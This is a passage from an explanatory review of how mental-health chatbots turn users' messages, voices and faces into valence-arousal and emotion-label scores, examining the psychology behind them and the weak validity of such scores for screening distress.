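# Emotion vectors for users of AI systems: scientific validity and risks in mental-health use

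## What an emotion vector is and what would make it valid

An emotion vector is a short list of numbers that stands for an emotional state. A program can store, compare and act on these lists when a person types, speaks or faces a camera. The list usually has two numbers, one for valence (how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is) and one for arousal (how activated or calm it is). Some systems add dominance, or how much in control a person feels. Research groups have built emotion vectors into mental-health chatbots, where the numbers can change what the chatbot tells someone in distress.

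Suppose a user of such an app types "I'm fine, just tired", and the app stores a valence of −0.3 and an arousal of −0.6, on scales from −1 to 1. If these numbers are meant to measure the user, they mean that the user currently feels somewhat bad and quite low on energy. They don't show the cause, which could be a ten-mile run, a newborn, or a depression that began three weeks ago. The negative valence also contradicts the user's statement that they are fine.

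Two recent papers describe chatbots that use records like this. *PromptSense* (Lee, Zhou and Sun, 2026) presents a prototype mental-health chatbot that adds lines such as "user's valence is 0.49 and user's arousal is 0.67" to the instructions a language model receives before it answers. The scale runs from 0 to 1, so 0.49 is about neutral; on a scale from −1 to 1, it would mean clearly pleasant. *MEM-STRESS* (2026) is a field study of a stress-management chatbot whose users rate their own valence, arousal and dominance from 1 to 9 before a session. Fixed rules then turn the ratings into phrases, so an arousal rating of 3 or less becomes "you may feel drained or low on energy". The two chatbots' records have much the same form, but the software in *PromptSense* infers its numbers from the user's wording, and most of the validity problems come from that inference.

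### Core affect and emotion

The two-number description comes from psychology, mainly from James Russell of Boston College. In 1999, Russell and the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett adopted the term core affect for simply feeling good or bad, energised or drained. Russell's 2003 paper, *Core Affect and the Psychological Construction of Emotion*, built a general account of emotion on core affect and compared the feeling to felt body temperature. A person can notice it at any time, even without having a word for it or knowing what caused it. Everyone is always in some state of core affect, so a single point on a graph can represent it, with pleasure on the horizontal axis and arousal on the vertical. The centre is neutral and the edges are extreme.

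The circumplex is a circle of feeling words laid over that map. In an interview with Scarantino (2016), Russell explained that people rate how well each word on a list fits their current state, and the correlations between the ratings determine where each word goes. Words that people tend to endorse together sit close, opposites such as happy and sad sit half a circle apart, and uncorrelated words sit at right angles. Russell published the model in 1980, and it fitted self-reports surprisingly well.

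The imaginary app's point, at −0.3 and −0.6, falls in the lower left of the circle, where feelings are unpleasant and low in energy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) includes a drawing of the circle with "fatigued", "lethargic", "depressed" and "sad" side by side in that region. Even correct coordinates therefore give an app little help in telling ordinary tiredness from depression.

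Arousal can also be mistaken for severity. On Russell's map, a state is more extreme the farther it is from the centre in any direction, including downwards, so exhausted despair is extreme but low in arousal. Yet Lee and colleagues define arousal as emotional intensity, and the rules in *MEM-STRESS* turn an arousal rating of 7 or more into "this feels pretty intense right now". Software that uses arousal to measure severity will tend to rate a flat, hopeless user's state as less severe than an agitated user's.

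Dominance is a less settled dimension. *Evaluating Human-LLM Representation Alignment* (2025), a study of how language models handle emotion in sentences, gives "confident" and "powerful" as high-dominance words and "helpless" and "submissive" as low ones. Russell used the dimension in early work with Albert Mehrabian on the moods that places create, then left it out of the circumplex. He told Scarantino that he did so because a person can feel good or drained for no known external reason, whereas feeling in control only makes sense in relation to something outside the person. Without dominance, fear and anger land close together on the circle, because both are unpleasant and high in arousal.

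Russell accepts the criticism and extends it. Anger, fear, jealousy, guilt, acute grief and several other emotions could all occur with identical core affect, so something else has to distinguish them. In his 2003 account, a person having a typical emotion also attributes the feeling to an object, which is the person, thing or event it is about. They then weigh what the event means, act on it, and may recognise the whole experience as a named emotion. Valence and arousal can describe how bad and drained someone feels after losing a job, but not that they attribute the feeling to the dismissal, see no quick way back, stop answering friends and think "I'm grieving".

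People can also misattribute their core affect, because they have no direct access to what changed it. Someone who feels bad because they slept badly may blame a partner. Some states on the map are not emotions, and Russell lists "tired" among them. The app's two numbers could therefore accurately describe the user's core affect even when the user is having no emotion that anyone would name.

### What theories of emotion imply for a score

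Russell's account is one position in an old dispute that is relevant to whether there is anything definite for an entry such as "sadness 0.5" to measure.

Basic emotion theories hold that evolution produced a small set of distinct emotions, each a coordinated response to a recurring problem such as danger or loss. Paul Ekman, the best-known proponent, argued for six: happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise. If that is right, each number in an emotion vector could stand for a naturally distinct emotion. The main support comes from studies in dozens of countries in which observers matched photographed faces to emotion words with significant agreement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics reply that choosing from a short list inflates agreement and that many of the faces were posed. They add that nobody has convincingly shown a distinctive bodily or neural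 pattern for each emotion. Defenders answer that people regulate their reactions, that laboratory stimuli are often too weak, and that some newer meta-analyses do find emotion-specific patterns.

Psychological constructionists, including Russell, deny that fear or anger is a single built-in mechanism. They think people assemble each episode from more general ingredients, such as core affect, and that the word "fear" covers a family of loosely similar events. In Lisa Feldman Barrett's version, the most influential, being afraid means categorising an unpleasant, highly aroused state using the concept of fear. Opponents object that this confuses having an emotion with labelling it, and implies that infants and animals have no emotions and that adults cannot mislabel their own. Barrett has published a reply. The last objection matters for measurement because, if adults could not mislabel their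 emotions, a user's own label would be correct by definition. Russell avoids this problem by holding that categorisation shapes only a person's awareness of being afraid, so the episode can occur without being categorised.

Appraisal theories explain emotions by how a person evaluates events. Magda Arnold, who began the modern work in 1960, proposed that people judge a situation as good or bad, present or absent, and easy or hard to attain or avoid. Fear follows when someone judges a situation to be bad, not yet present and hard to avoid. Richard Lazarus later added questions such as who is to blame, which separates guilt from other unpleasant states. The approach explains why the same event produces different emotions in different people. The evidence is its weak point. Critics argue that when people report their appraisals, they may be revealing beliefs about when an emotion is appropriate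 rather than what caused it. Klaus Scherer, another appraisal theorist, has responded to this criticism.

These positions may conflict less than their advocates think. Van Heijst, Kret and Ploeger (2023), in *Basic Emotions or Constructed Emotions*, conclude that basic emotion theories explain emotion while Barrett's theory explains feeling, and that the two could supplement each other. The practical consequence for an app is similar under all three theories, because each treats a typical emotional episode as having several parts, and a pair of coordinates covers only one of them. Russell told Scarantino that the parts correlate surprisingly weakly, so it is risky to infer the others from the one a program detects.

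### Three kinds of vector

An affect score is a system's estimate of valence, arousal and sometimes dominance. A label vector has one number for each named emotion, such as anger 0.2 and sadness 0.5. PromptSense computes both. One part of the program produces the affect score, and another scores each message against the categories of GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments that annotators sorted into 27 emotions plus neutral. One output can be more useful than the other. In the sample instructions that contain the valence of 0.49, the named emotion is listed only as unclear.

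The numbers in a label vector can mean different things. *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (Giordano, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2026) uses shares of votes, so if three of five listeners hear joy in a recording and two hear surprise, the vector is joy 0.6, surprise 0.4. In other systems, the number is the program's confidence that a label applies, or an estimate of how strong the feeling is. Lee and colleagues treat confidence as strength. Their program converts a probability of 0.8 or more into the words "very high", and a sample instruction then states that the user "is feeling very high levels of nervousness". A program can assign a high probability to nervousness in someone who is only slightly nervous, and this conversion would then describe that person as very nervous.

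A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can look for an emotion direction, meaning a direction in which these numbers shift when the text involves a particular emotion, such as fear. Many papers call this an emotion vector too. It describes how the model handles the concept of fear, whether the fear belongs to the user, a character in a story or nobody in particular. Developers normally offer only affect scores and label vectors as measurements of a user.

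### Four things a score might describe

Even an affect score with a clear scale can have more than one target. For the message "I'm fine, just tired", four candidates come apart:

| Target | What it would be in this case | Who could supply evidence |
|---|---|---|
| What the person feels | Perhaps fatigue, perhaps grief | The user, reporting their own state |
| What the person expresses | Mild tiredness and no wish for help | The user, explaining what they meant |
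| What an observer perceives | Tiredness, or a polite brush-off | Readers of the message |
| What the words usually denote | The ordinary emotional tone of "fine" and "tired" | People who rate words out of context |

Each of these is a legitimate target. A search tool for audio clips, for example, may need to know how a voice sounds to listeners, but not the speaker's private state. The error is to collect evidence about one target and report a result about another. The valence and arousal part of PromptSense learned from a lexicon of ratings for more than 55,000 English words, which is evidence about what words denote, but the instructions sent to the language model present the result as a description of the user. Another line in those instructions gives the user's mental state as 78.45% "self.offmychest". This is the name of a Reddit forum whose posts served as one of the training categories,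 so the figure reflects how much a message resembles posts from that forum.

Giordano and colleagues measured one of these gaps using an Italian collection of 6,902 recordings, in which 431 speakers acted out assigned emotions. Five listeners judged each clip. Individual judgements matched the assigned emotion 66.4% of the time. The most frequent answer among the five matched it for 79.1% of all clips, but for only 67% of fear clips, the lowest rate of any emotion. Because the speakers were acting, neither the assigned emotions nor the listeners' judgements show what anyone felt, and the collection contains no other evidence of felt emotion.

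### Reliability and validity

A reliable measure is consistent, so it gives about the same score twice if a user's mood has not changed. For text, it might score "I'm fine, just tired" and "just tired, I'm fine" alike. Reliability is usually checked by repeating a test after some days, but this is harder with mood because mood changes, and a score that never moved in a month would be suspect. For human annotators, reliability means that different people assign similar labels. Agreement among the Italian listeners was 0.476 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

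A measure has construct validity if it captures the thing it is named after. A "mood" score that rises with every exclamation mark measures punctuation instead of mood. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) compares reliability to precision in statistics, and construct validity to freedom from bias. A bathroom scale that always reads four kilos too heavy is precise but biased, and repeated weighings will not reveal the error.

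Nobody can observe a mood directly, so researchers use several kinds of evidence to argue for construct validity. One is convergent validity, which is agreement with a different measure of the same thing. For example, an app's valence score should correlate with the user's own mood rating from the same hour. The comparison measure needs to be independent. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) repeats a warning that a supposed gold standard may share the limitations of the measure being tested. Two programs that learned from the same word ratings will agree on how to score "tired" simply because they share those ratings.

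A measure has discriminant validity when it does not track things it should not track. A score for depressed mood should not merely track lack of sleep, and a score for anxiety should not duplicate the score for depression. Tests of social intelligence had this problem because they correlated highly with tests of mental alertness. The problem is acute for affect scores because many different unpleasant states share the same coordinates.

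Criterion validity is how well a measure predicts an outcome that matters. In the procedure Cronbach and Meehl (1955) describe, a researcher gives the test, obtains an independent measure of the outcome for the same people, and computes the correlation. For example, a researcher might check whether a month of valence scores predicts the result of a later clinical interview for depression. Scores that did so would be useful, but this would not prove that they measure mood, because something that isn't a measure of mood, such as typing at four in the morning, might also predict the result.

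*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) sets a stricter standard, under which a test is valid if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the results. For text, this means that a change in feeling must change what the user writes, and the change in writing must change the score. If a user types "I'm fine, just tired" on both good days and terrible ones, the score fails this standard for that user, however well the program performs on other people. Theories of emotion also disagree about which attributes exist. A constructionist can accept that valence exists and still doubt that "anger" names one attribute that a label vector could measure.

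Many testing specialists prefer to ask whether the evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of a score. The strength of evidence needed then depends on the stakes. PromptSense both recommends songs and screens for suicidal thoughts. A rough valence estimate may be good enough for picking a song, but screening needs stronger evidence.

In the app example, the user's father died on Tuesday. The program returns −0.3 and −0.6 every time it reads the user's message, so its reliability is perfect. Three annotators read the same message and also choose "tired, slightly negative", so the developer truthfully reports high agreement with human judgement. The evaluation could not have exposed the error, because the program and the annotators had only the same four words and nobody asked the user.

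Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026), in *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, found that readers agreed with one another more than with the writer about the emotion a post expressed. They collected 7,200 social media posts with images from 1,101 writers, who reported both the emotion they had felt and the emotion they expressed in the post. Three readers then judged each of 1,440 posts. On F1, an accuracy measure on which 1 is perfect, readers matched one another at 0.57 and the writer's report of the expressed emotion at 0.47. For joy, the figures were 0.82 and 0.58. Taking the majority vote of the three readers raised the match with writers only to 0.48, since voting can correct individual mistakes but not a misunderstanding the readers share.

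Those figures are for expressed emotion, which is easier to identify than felt emotion. In about 10% of posts, the main emotion the author expressed differed from the main one they had felt, and on those posts the readers' F1 fell by a further 0.25. The authors were English speakers in Britain and Ireland writing for an audience, and people may be franker or more guarded with a therapy app. Bagdon and colleagues found that authors tended to leave out negative emotions they had felt and rarely added ones they had not, which is still a concern for anyone scoring distress.

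## How systems turn messages, voices and faces into numbers

An affect score usually starts with people rating material they did not produce, like the readers in Bagdon and colleagues' study, who judged other people's posts. Developers choose a scale, collect ratings and average them. They then train a model to predict the average for new material, convert its output to the app's own scale, smooth it over several messages and set a threshold at which the app responds. Some systems skip a step, but the final number always depends on what the raters were asked.

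### Ratings and scales

Amy Beth Warriner and colleagues published ratings of almost 14,000 English words in 2013. According to *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications* (2024), they asked people to "rate how you felt while reading each word". For the NRC-VAD lexicon, Saif Mohammad of the National Research Council Canada asked about the words rather than the raters' feelings. *Obtaining Reliable Human Ratings of Valence, Arousal, and Dominance* (Mohammad, 2018) describes showing raters four words at a time and asking which was most associated with happiness, pleasure or hopefulness, and which was least. A word's valence is the share of times raters chose it as most associated minus the share of times they chose it as least associated, converted to a scale from 0 to 1. If raters choose a word as most associated in 30 of 48 judgements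 and least associated in 6, it gets (30 − 6)/48 = 0.5, which becomes 0.75 on the final scale.

The two lexicons both score valence, arousal and dominance, but they agree less than those shared terms suggest. For words in both, the scores correlate at 0.81 for valence, 0.62 for arousal and only 0.33 for dominance, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. Part of the disagreement is noise in the ratings. When researchers split the raters in half at random and compared the two sets of averages, the arousal scores correlated at 0.90 in Mohammad's lexicon and 0.69 in Warriner's. Mohammad also suspects that Warriner's raters confused dominance with valence, because their ratings of the two correlated at 0.72. An app's dominance scores could therefore change a great deal if its developer swapped one lexicon for the other.

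*NRC VAD Lexicon v2* (Mohammad, 2025) extended the lexicon to about 55,000 words and phrases. About eight people rated each new term from −3 to 3, and Mohammad averaged the ratings and converted them to a scale from −1 to 1. The split-half correlations were 0.96 or higher on all three dimensions. Raters were told to choose answers that most English speakers would agree with, so these correlations show a strong consensus about what words suggest.

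Converting between scales takes one line of arithmetic:

new score = 2 × (old score − lowest possible) ÷ (highest possible − lowest possible) − 1

This turns 0.188 on a scale from 0 to 1 into −0.624 on a scale from −1 to 1. Developers also need to check the direction of the scale. Warriner's participants used 1 for happy and 9 for unhappy, and *Emosaic* (2020) notes that the researchers later reversed the valence and arousal ratings so that high numbers meant happy and excited. A developer who mixed reversed and unreversed ratings would record unhappy ratings as happy ones.

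### Averaging the words in a message

The simplest text method looks up each word in a lexicon and takes the average. *Language-based Valence and Arousal Expressions between the United States and China* (2024) used it to score posts on Twitter and Weibo:

valence of message = sum of (times a word appears × valence of that word) ÷ number of words

Arousal works the same way. Suppose a user types "I was so excited, and now I just feel empty", and the program counts only the two words that name feelings. These are the NRC-VAD coordinates, converted to the scale from −1 to 1:

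| | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|
| excited | 0.816 | 0.862 |
| empty | −0.624 | −0.634 |
| Average for the message | 0.096 | 0.114 |
| rooted (for comparison) | 0.020 | 0.054 |

The message describes a collapse in mood, but its score is close to neutral, and the nearest word in the table is "rooted". Averaging discards word order, so "I was so empty, and now I just feel excited" gets the same score.

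Negation makes the scores less accurate. A plain lookup scores "I'm not excited" the same as "excited", as very pleasant and very energetic. Some programs reverse the signs after a "not", which gives −0.816 for pleasantness and −0.862 for energy. Those scores are more unpleasant and more lethargic than the ones for "empty", although the user may only be lukewarm about a party. The same rule gives "I don't feel empty any more" a score close to elation, when the user may mean calm or relief.

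Ignoring context causes other errors. In "my sister is excited and I feel empty", the excitement is the sister's, but the average still counts it. Idioms also cause errors because their emotional meaning may not follow from their individual words. *Breaking Bad* (Mohammad, 2025) describes separate ratings for about 10,000 common phrases, such as "cold shoulder" and "kicked the bucket". A program can look for these phrases before it looks up single words, but this won't help with sarcasm or unlisted expressions.

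Users who write in languages other than English may get scores based on the opinions of English speakers. The lexicon's home page, *The NRC Valence, Arousal, and Dominance (NRC-VAD) Lexicon* (Mohammad, 2018), offers versions in more than 100 languages. These versions use Google Translate's translations of the English words and keep the English scores. According to the page, some translations may be wrong.

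Mohammad tells users of the lexicon not to "draw inferences about a single sentence or utterance" from the ratings of its words. Mohammad recommends comparing large amounts of text, such as thousands of words from one year with thousands from the next, and describing any difference as a change in word use rather than in the speakers. A therapy app that scores each message as it arrives goes against this advice. *Emotion-Aware Embedding Fusion in Large Language Models* (2025) nevertheless proposes a psychotherapy chatbot that averages words' sentiment scores into a sentence score, though it combines the result with a language model's representation of the whole sentence.

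### Training a model on rated sentences

A regressor is a model that predicts a number. To train one for valence, a developer gives it a sentence, compares its prediction with the average human rating, adjusts the model to reduce the error, and repeats this for thousands of sentences. The model processes the words together, so it can learn that "not" changes the meaning of "excited". The usual training set is EmoBank, which has about 10,000 English sentences, each rated by five people for valence, arousal and dominance.

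In *Deep learning-based dimensional emotion recognition for conversational agent-based cognitive behavioral therapy*, Striegl, Richter and colleagues (2024) built a regressor for therapy chatbots. Ten thousand sentences were too few to train it, so they added 58,000 Reddit comments from GoEmotions and 7,503 sentences from ISEAR, an international survey about emotional experiences. Those two collections have named emotions instead of ratings, so the team looked up each name's coordinates in the NRC-VAD lexicon.

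As a result, nobody had rated the valence or arousal of about 87% of the 75,503 training examples. *Dimensional Distribution Emotion State* (2026) lists the coordinates of "sadness" as −0.896, −0.424 and −0.672. Converting labels to coordinates this way gives a comment about a cancelled picnic and one about a bereavement the same three numbers if annotators labelled both as sadness, so a model can't learn degrees of sadness from such examples.

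Striegl and colleagues reported that the model's predictions on EmoBank correlated with human ratings at 0.90 for valence, 0.77 for arousal and 0.64 for dominance, higher than earlier models. However, the test included sentences that the model had seen in training. When they tested it on CrowdFlower, a collection of tweets they had kept out of training, the correlations fell to 0.53, 0.20 and 0.46. They note that the quality of CrowdFlower's labels varies, which may account for some of the drop. But a new user's messages would also be new to the model, so the lower figures are the better guide to how it would perform in an app.

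### Asking a language model for a rating

A developer can also skip the training and ask a general-purpose language model to rate a text. *Using large language models to estimate features of multi-word expressions* (2024) did this with GPT-4o, using a prompt selected by comparing the model's answers with Warriner's word ratings. Human ratings are still the standard for judging the answers, though the developer doesn't train a model on them.

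The Japanese-language paper *ユーザ感情に整合するLLM応答方針の設計に向けて* (Ono, Mochida and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 mini and GPT-4.1 on EmoBank. The models rated each sentence from 1 to 5 on valence, arousal and dominance, and the researchers compared these scores with human ratings made from a reader's point of view. The correlations were 0.76 to 0.79 for valence, 0.48 to 0.50 for arousal and 0.39 to 0.47 for dominance. A correlation of 0.5 means that the model's estimates account for about a quarter of the variation in the human ratings.

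The team suspected that the models were processing the sentences too shallowly, so they varied how much reasoning the models did before answering. This made almost no difference, except that dominance scores improved when GPT-5 mini went from no reasoning to a little. Newer models may do better. However, a specialised regressor that the same team trained on EmoBank reached only 0.55 for arousal and 0.52 for dominance, which suggests that much of the difficulty lies in the ratings or in the sentences themselves, since a single sentence often doesn't reveal how activated its writer is.

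| Method | Tested on | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word lookup with a negation check (Striegl and colleagues) | EmoBank | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Regressor (Striegl and colleagues) | EmoBank, including training sentences | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| The same regressor | CrowdFlower tweets, not used in training | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| Regressor (Ono and colleagues) | EmoBank test sentences | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
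| GPT-5 mini, low reasoning | EmoBank | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4.1, no reasoning prompt | EmoBank | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.45 |

Every figure in the table measures agreement with annotators, not with what the writers reported feeling. The test material is general English text and tweets, not conversations with a therapist. The correlations also cover thousands of unrelated texts, so a model can score well by distinguishing a text about a funeral from one about a holiday. A mood-tracking app has to detect smaller differences, such as when the same person feels bad on Monday and worse on Tuesday. Ono and colleagues advise developers to ask users what state they are in rather than infer it from estimated arousal or dominance.

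### Faces, voices and sensors

Models for other kinds of input learn in much the same way. Face models take images, voice models take features such as pitch and speaking rate, and models for wearable data take signals such as heart rate or skin conductance. Each learns to predict a valence or arousal label that someone has attached to the recording.

*Datasets for Valence and Arousal Inference* (Schneider, Pavlitska and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 datasets published between 2008 and 2024. Outside observers supplied all the labels in 13 of them, six used participants' self-reports, and six used both. The largest datasets tend to have no self-reports, because their makers took images or videos from the web and could not ask the people in them. AffectNet, for example, has more than 287,000 training images. IEMOCAP, an older dataset, has 12 hours of video and speech recordings of ten actors.

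The datasets also use different scales. AffectNet uses values from −1 to 1, AFEW-VA uses whole numbers from −10 to 10, and CLAS gives only the quarter of the valence-arousal plane that a person's state falls in. A developer who merges these datasets can convert the AffectNet and AFEW-VA numbers to a common scale, but can't recover precise values from the CLAS labels.

Instructions to observers can confuse arousal with severity. *VAD-Net* (2025), a project on facial expressions, told its annotators that arousal "measures the intensity or arousal level of an emotion" and that low arousal meant calm or relaxed. These instructions don't make clear how to rate a face that shows exhausted despair, which is intense but low in energy.

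### What a correlation can hide

The text studies above report Pearson correlations, which are not lowered by a constant shift or a uniform change of scale in a model's scores. Suppose annotators give four messages valences of −0.6, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, and a model gives the same messages 0.0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The order and relative spacing match, so the correlation is 1. But the model has scored the most distressed message as neutral, and an app that responded to any valence below −0.4 would miss it.

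Researchers who work on faces and voices often use the concordance correlation coefficient, which penalises this kind of error:

CCC = 2 × covariance ÷ (variance of ratings + variance of predictions + (mean rating − mean prediction)²)

The covariance measures how far the ratings and predictions rise and fall together. The coefficient falls when the model's average is too high or too low, because the last term in the denominator grows. It also falls when the predictions are too bunched together or too spread out, and it reaches 1 only if every prediction equals the human rating. In the example, the covariance is 0.1, the variances are 0.2 and 0.05, and the means are 0 and 0.3, so the coefficient is 0.2 ÷ 0.34, or about 0.59.

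### Angles, intensities and label vectors

Some programs convert valence (v) and arousal (a) into a direction and a distance from neutral:

intensity = √(v² + a²)

angle = atan2(a, v)

The function atan2 gives the angle of a point, counted anticlockwise from the pleasant end of the valence axis. The imaginary app places "I'm fine, just tired" at (−0.3, −0.6), which gives an intensity of 0.67 and an angle of 243 degrees, in the lower left of the circle.

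The formulas work only if neutral is at zero. PromptSense's sample scores of 0.49 and 0.67 are on a scale from 0 to 1. Without conversion, they give an intensity of 0.83 and an angle of 54 degrees, which looks like strong, pleasant excitement. Converted to the scale from −1 to 1, they give an intensity of 0.34 and an angle of 93 degrees, which is moderate activation with no clear pleasantness.

Small errors also change the angle a lot near the centre. The message with "excited" and "empty" has an angle of 50 degrees, on the pleasant side. Lowering its valence by 0.2, a small error for any of these methods, moves it to 132 degrees, on the unpleasant side. A program that names emotions by their angle should not name one when the intensity is this low.

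Label vectors have a different problem when their entries must sum to 1, as in many classifiers, which divide a fixed amount of probability among the labels. If the only labels are anger, sadness and fear, the message "what time do you open?" must still get a total of 1 across the three. Equal shares don't solve this, because a message that mixed all three emotions equally would get the same vector. A "neutral" label helps with the question about opening hours, but not with a message that expresses an emotion missing from the list.

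Requiring the scores to add up to 1 also hides changes in strength. Suppose a user's sadness is 0.8 and their anger 0.4 on Monday, and on Tuesday they are 0.2 and 0.1. Dividing each number by the day's total gives 0.67 and 0.33 on both days, so the record shows no change although both feelings are a quarter as strong on Tuesday. A developer can avoid this by scoring each emotion separately from 0 to 1, with no fixed total, provided that the scores measure the strength of the emotion and not the program's confidence.

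### Smoothing and acting on a score

Scores for single messages jump around, so a developer may smooth them. One common method mixes each new score with the previous smoothed value:

smoothed score = k × new score + (1 − k) × previous smoothed score

A small k makes smoothed valence steadier but slower to respond. Suppose k is 0.2, a user's smoothed valence is 0.3, and every message from then on scores −0.8. The smoothed values are 0.08, −0.10, −0.24, −0.35 and −0.44. An app that offers help when smoothed valence falls below −0.4 would do so only at the fifth message. A larger k would shorten the delay but let one misread joke trigger the offer.

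Striegl and colleagues built a chatbot that responds to regions of the plane instead of a single threshold. They chose five words from the lexicon ("empty", "threatened", "tranquil", "excited" and "rooted") and assigned each message to the word with the nearest coordinates. The chatbot then picked the prewritten reply for that word. Given the average of the word coordinates for "I was so excited, and now I just feel empty", it would have chosen the reply for "rooted".

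Striegl and colleagues tested the chatbot on 20 people without a diagnosed mental disorder. Ten used a version with the trained regressor and ten used one with word lookup. Ratings of the chatbot's empathy, fluency and relevance averaged 10.5 out of 15 with the regressor and 10.9 with word lookup, a difference that was not statistically significant. Satisfaction was 14.0 with the regressor and 16.4 with word lookup on a scale from 8 to 32, both below the midpoint of 20. With groups this small, the test could have missed a real benefit. The team's explanation is that both versions chose from the same five replies, so a more precise estimate had little chance to change what users read.

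### A running emotional profile: RACLETTE

RACLETTE is a chatbot that extends the process from scoring messages to screening for mental-health conditions. De Grandi, Ravenda and colleagues (*The Emotional Spectrum of LLMs*, 2025) built it by training Mistral 7B, a small language model, on empathetic conversations. After each user message, the model first predicts a word for the user's emotion and then writes a reply that takes the prediction into account.

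For each message, the program draws an emotion word ten times, choosing at random in proportion to the model's probabilities. In one example, a message about looking forward to a concert produced "anticipating" seven times and "excited" three times, so its vector is 0.7 and 0.3. Like PromptSense's probabilities, these proportions measure the model's confidence, not the strength of the user's feeling. RACLETTE averages the vectors over the conversation to form the user's profile, which always sums to 1. Because every message counts equally, each new one can change the profile less than the one before. After 40 messages, even a first mention of suicide can change any emotion's share by at most about 2.4 percentage points.

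RACLETTE's most frequent prediction matched the collection's label for 56% of single messages and 59% of whole conversations, compared with 42% to 53% for earlier systems. This scoring is somewhat harsh. In the concert example, "anticipating" counted as an error because the correct label was "excited".

To build profiles for mental-health conditions, De Grandi and colleagues ran the same model on 1,000 posts from each of a set of Reddit forums on topics such as depression, schizophrenia and addiction. They built a comparison profile from a separate collection of everyday dialogues. The method is meant to find which of these profiles is closest to a user's. One measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two profiles have identical proportions. The depression profile scored 0.97 against the profile from a suicide forum, so the method barely distinguishes the two. A made-up profile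 with equal amounts of every emotion scored 0.54 against the suicide profile, higher than the anxiety forum's 0.30.

A forum profile describes posts, whose writers may have no diagnosis. De Grandi and colleagues acknowledge that some posters ask for advice on behalf of relatives and others diagnose themselves. The researchers call for validation with people assessed by professionals.

They tested the matching on about 10,600 posts from a suicide forum and a casual conversation forum, not on people talking to RACLETTE. A post counted as a suicide risk if its closest match was the profile for suicide, depression, borderline personality disorder, bipolar disorder, PTSD, addiction or schizophrenia. The most cautious version flagged a post if any of three measures of closeness did, and it caught 95% of the posts from the suicide forum. Of the posts it flagged, 63% came from that forum. These figures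 and its overall accuracy of 72% imply that it also flagged nearly half of the casual posts.

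## What studies of emotion words and self-reports show about the two dimensions

A developer who scores messages for valence and arousal assumes that two numbers can describe how someone feels. Much of the evidence for this comes from studies in which university students sorted emotion words.

### Twenty-eight words in a circle

Until the late 1970s, most psychologists who analysed mood questionnaires concluded that there were between six and twelve feelings, such as sadness, anxiety and elation, that varied independently. Russell (1980) argued in *A Circumplex Model of Affect* that a circle with two dimensions, pleasure and arousal, described these feelings better, and tested the idea on 28 words, including "happy", "tense", "gloomy" and "calm".

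Thirty-six students at the University of British Columbia first sorted the words into eight categories: pleasure, excitement, arousal, distress, misery, depression, sleepiness and contentment. They then arranged the categories around a circle, with opposite feelings across from each other and similar feelings close together. Russell had predicted the order listed above, and 10 of the 36 students produced exactly that order. Russell also correlated the distances between categories on each student's circle with the predicted distances. The median correlation was 0.80, and the lowest was 0.19. Because the instructions asked for a circle, the task tested the order of the feelings but not whether a circle was the right shape.

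The sorting also gave each word an angle. Twenty-one students put "happy" under pleasure, eight under excitement, five under contentment and two under arousal. Averaging the positions of the categories they chose puts "happy" at 7.8 degrees, almost at the pleasant end of the valence axis. "Sad" was at 207.5 degrees and "tired" at 267.7.

A second group of 34 students provided stronger evidence, because nobody asked them to make a circle. Russell chose people who had never taken a psychology course, in case the first group had learned about emotion dimensions in class. The students in the second group sorted the 28 words into 4 piles of similar feelings, then into 7, 10 and 13. Russell analysed the piles with multidimensional scaling, which is like reconstructing a map from a table of distances between cities. A program arranges 28 points so that words people often put together are close and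 words they rarely put together are far apart. It can do this in one, two or more dimensions, and each arrangement gets a misfit score. The misfit was 0.288 for one dimension, 0.073 for two and 0.053 for three, so the second dimension improved the fit a lot and the third very little. In two dimensions, the words formed a rough ring, with pleasantness along one axis and arousal along the other.

Other people had rated the same words directly for pleasure and arousal. Their ratings produced nearly the same map, and each of the three maps accounted for 94% or 95% of the variation in the others.

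All three tasks measured what people know about emotion words, and a student who has never been depressed can still put "depressed" next to "gloomy". For evidence about feelings, Russell used ratings from 343 students of how accurately each of 518 adjectives described how they had felt so far that day. He analysed the ratings for the same 28 words, using synonyms for two that were missing, and looked for a few combined scores that captured as much of the variation in the answers as possible. The first two captured 45.8% of it, and the words again formed a ring.

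The two dimensions left more than half of the variation unexplained. Some of it was noise, because answers about single words are unreliable and people use rating scales differently, but some of it concerned emotions. When Russell kept five combined scores instead of two, one covered only "angry" and "annoyed", and another covered "afraid", "alarmed" and "astonished". The students' answers therefore contained information for telling anger from fear that would mostly be lost with only two scores. Russell responded that the five scores overlapped, and that analysing them together gave roughly the same two dimensions as before.

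Russell thought that the self-reports matched the word tasks because people interpret their own feelings with the same concepts they use to judge other people's. A less favourable explanation is that both tasks mainly measure vocabulary. Russell noted that people who tick "happy" also tick "delighted" because the two words often describe the same state. *Synthetic Emotions and the Illusion of Measurement* (2025) argues that people who answer items such as "I often feel sad" draw on their beliefs about themselves, not a present feeling. Newer evidence for the two dimensions often has the same limit. *Emotion knowledge is structured in a grid-like coordinate system* (2026) reports a map-like pattern of brain activity for faces and phrases arranged by valence and arousal, but its subject is knowledge of emotion. The same caution applies to the circles that researchers find inside language models,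 because these models learn from text.

### The circle flattens when people report their moods

Lisa Feldman Barrett, then publishing as Lisa Feldman, found that self-reports don't quite reproduce the circle that people make from words. They should reproduce it if they measured only vocabulary. For *Variations in the Circumplex Structure of Mood* (1995), ten students rated the similarity of all 120 pairs of 16 mood words. Three other groups, of 72, 120 and 312 students, rated how well the same words described their mood at that moment.

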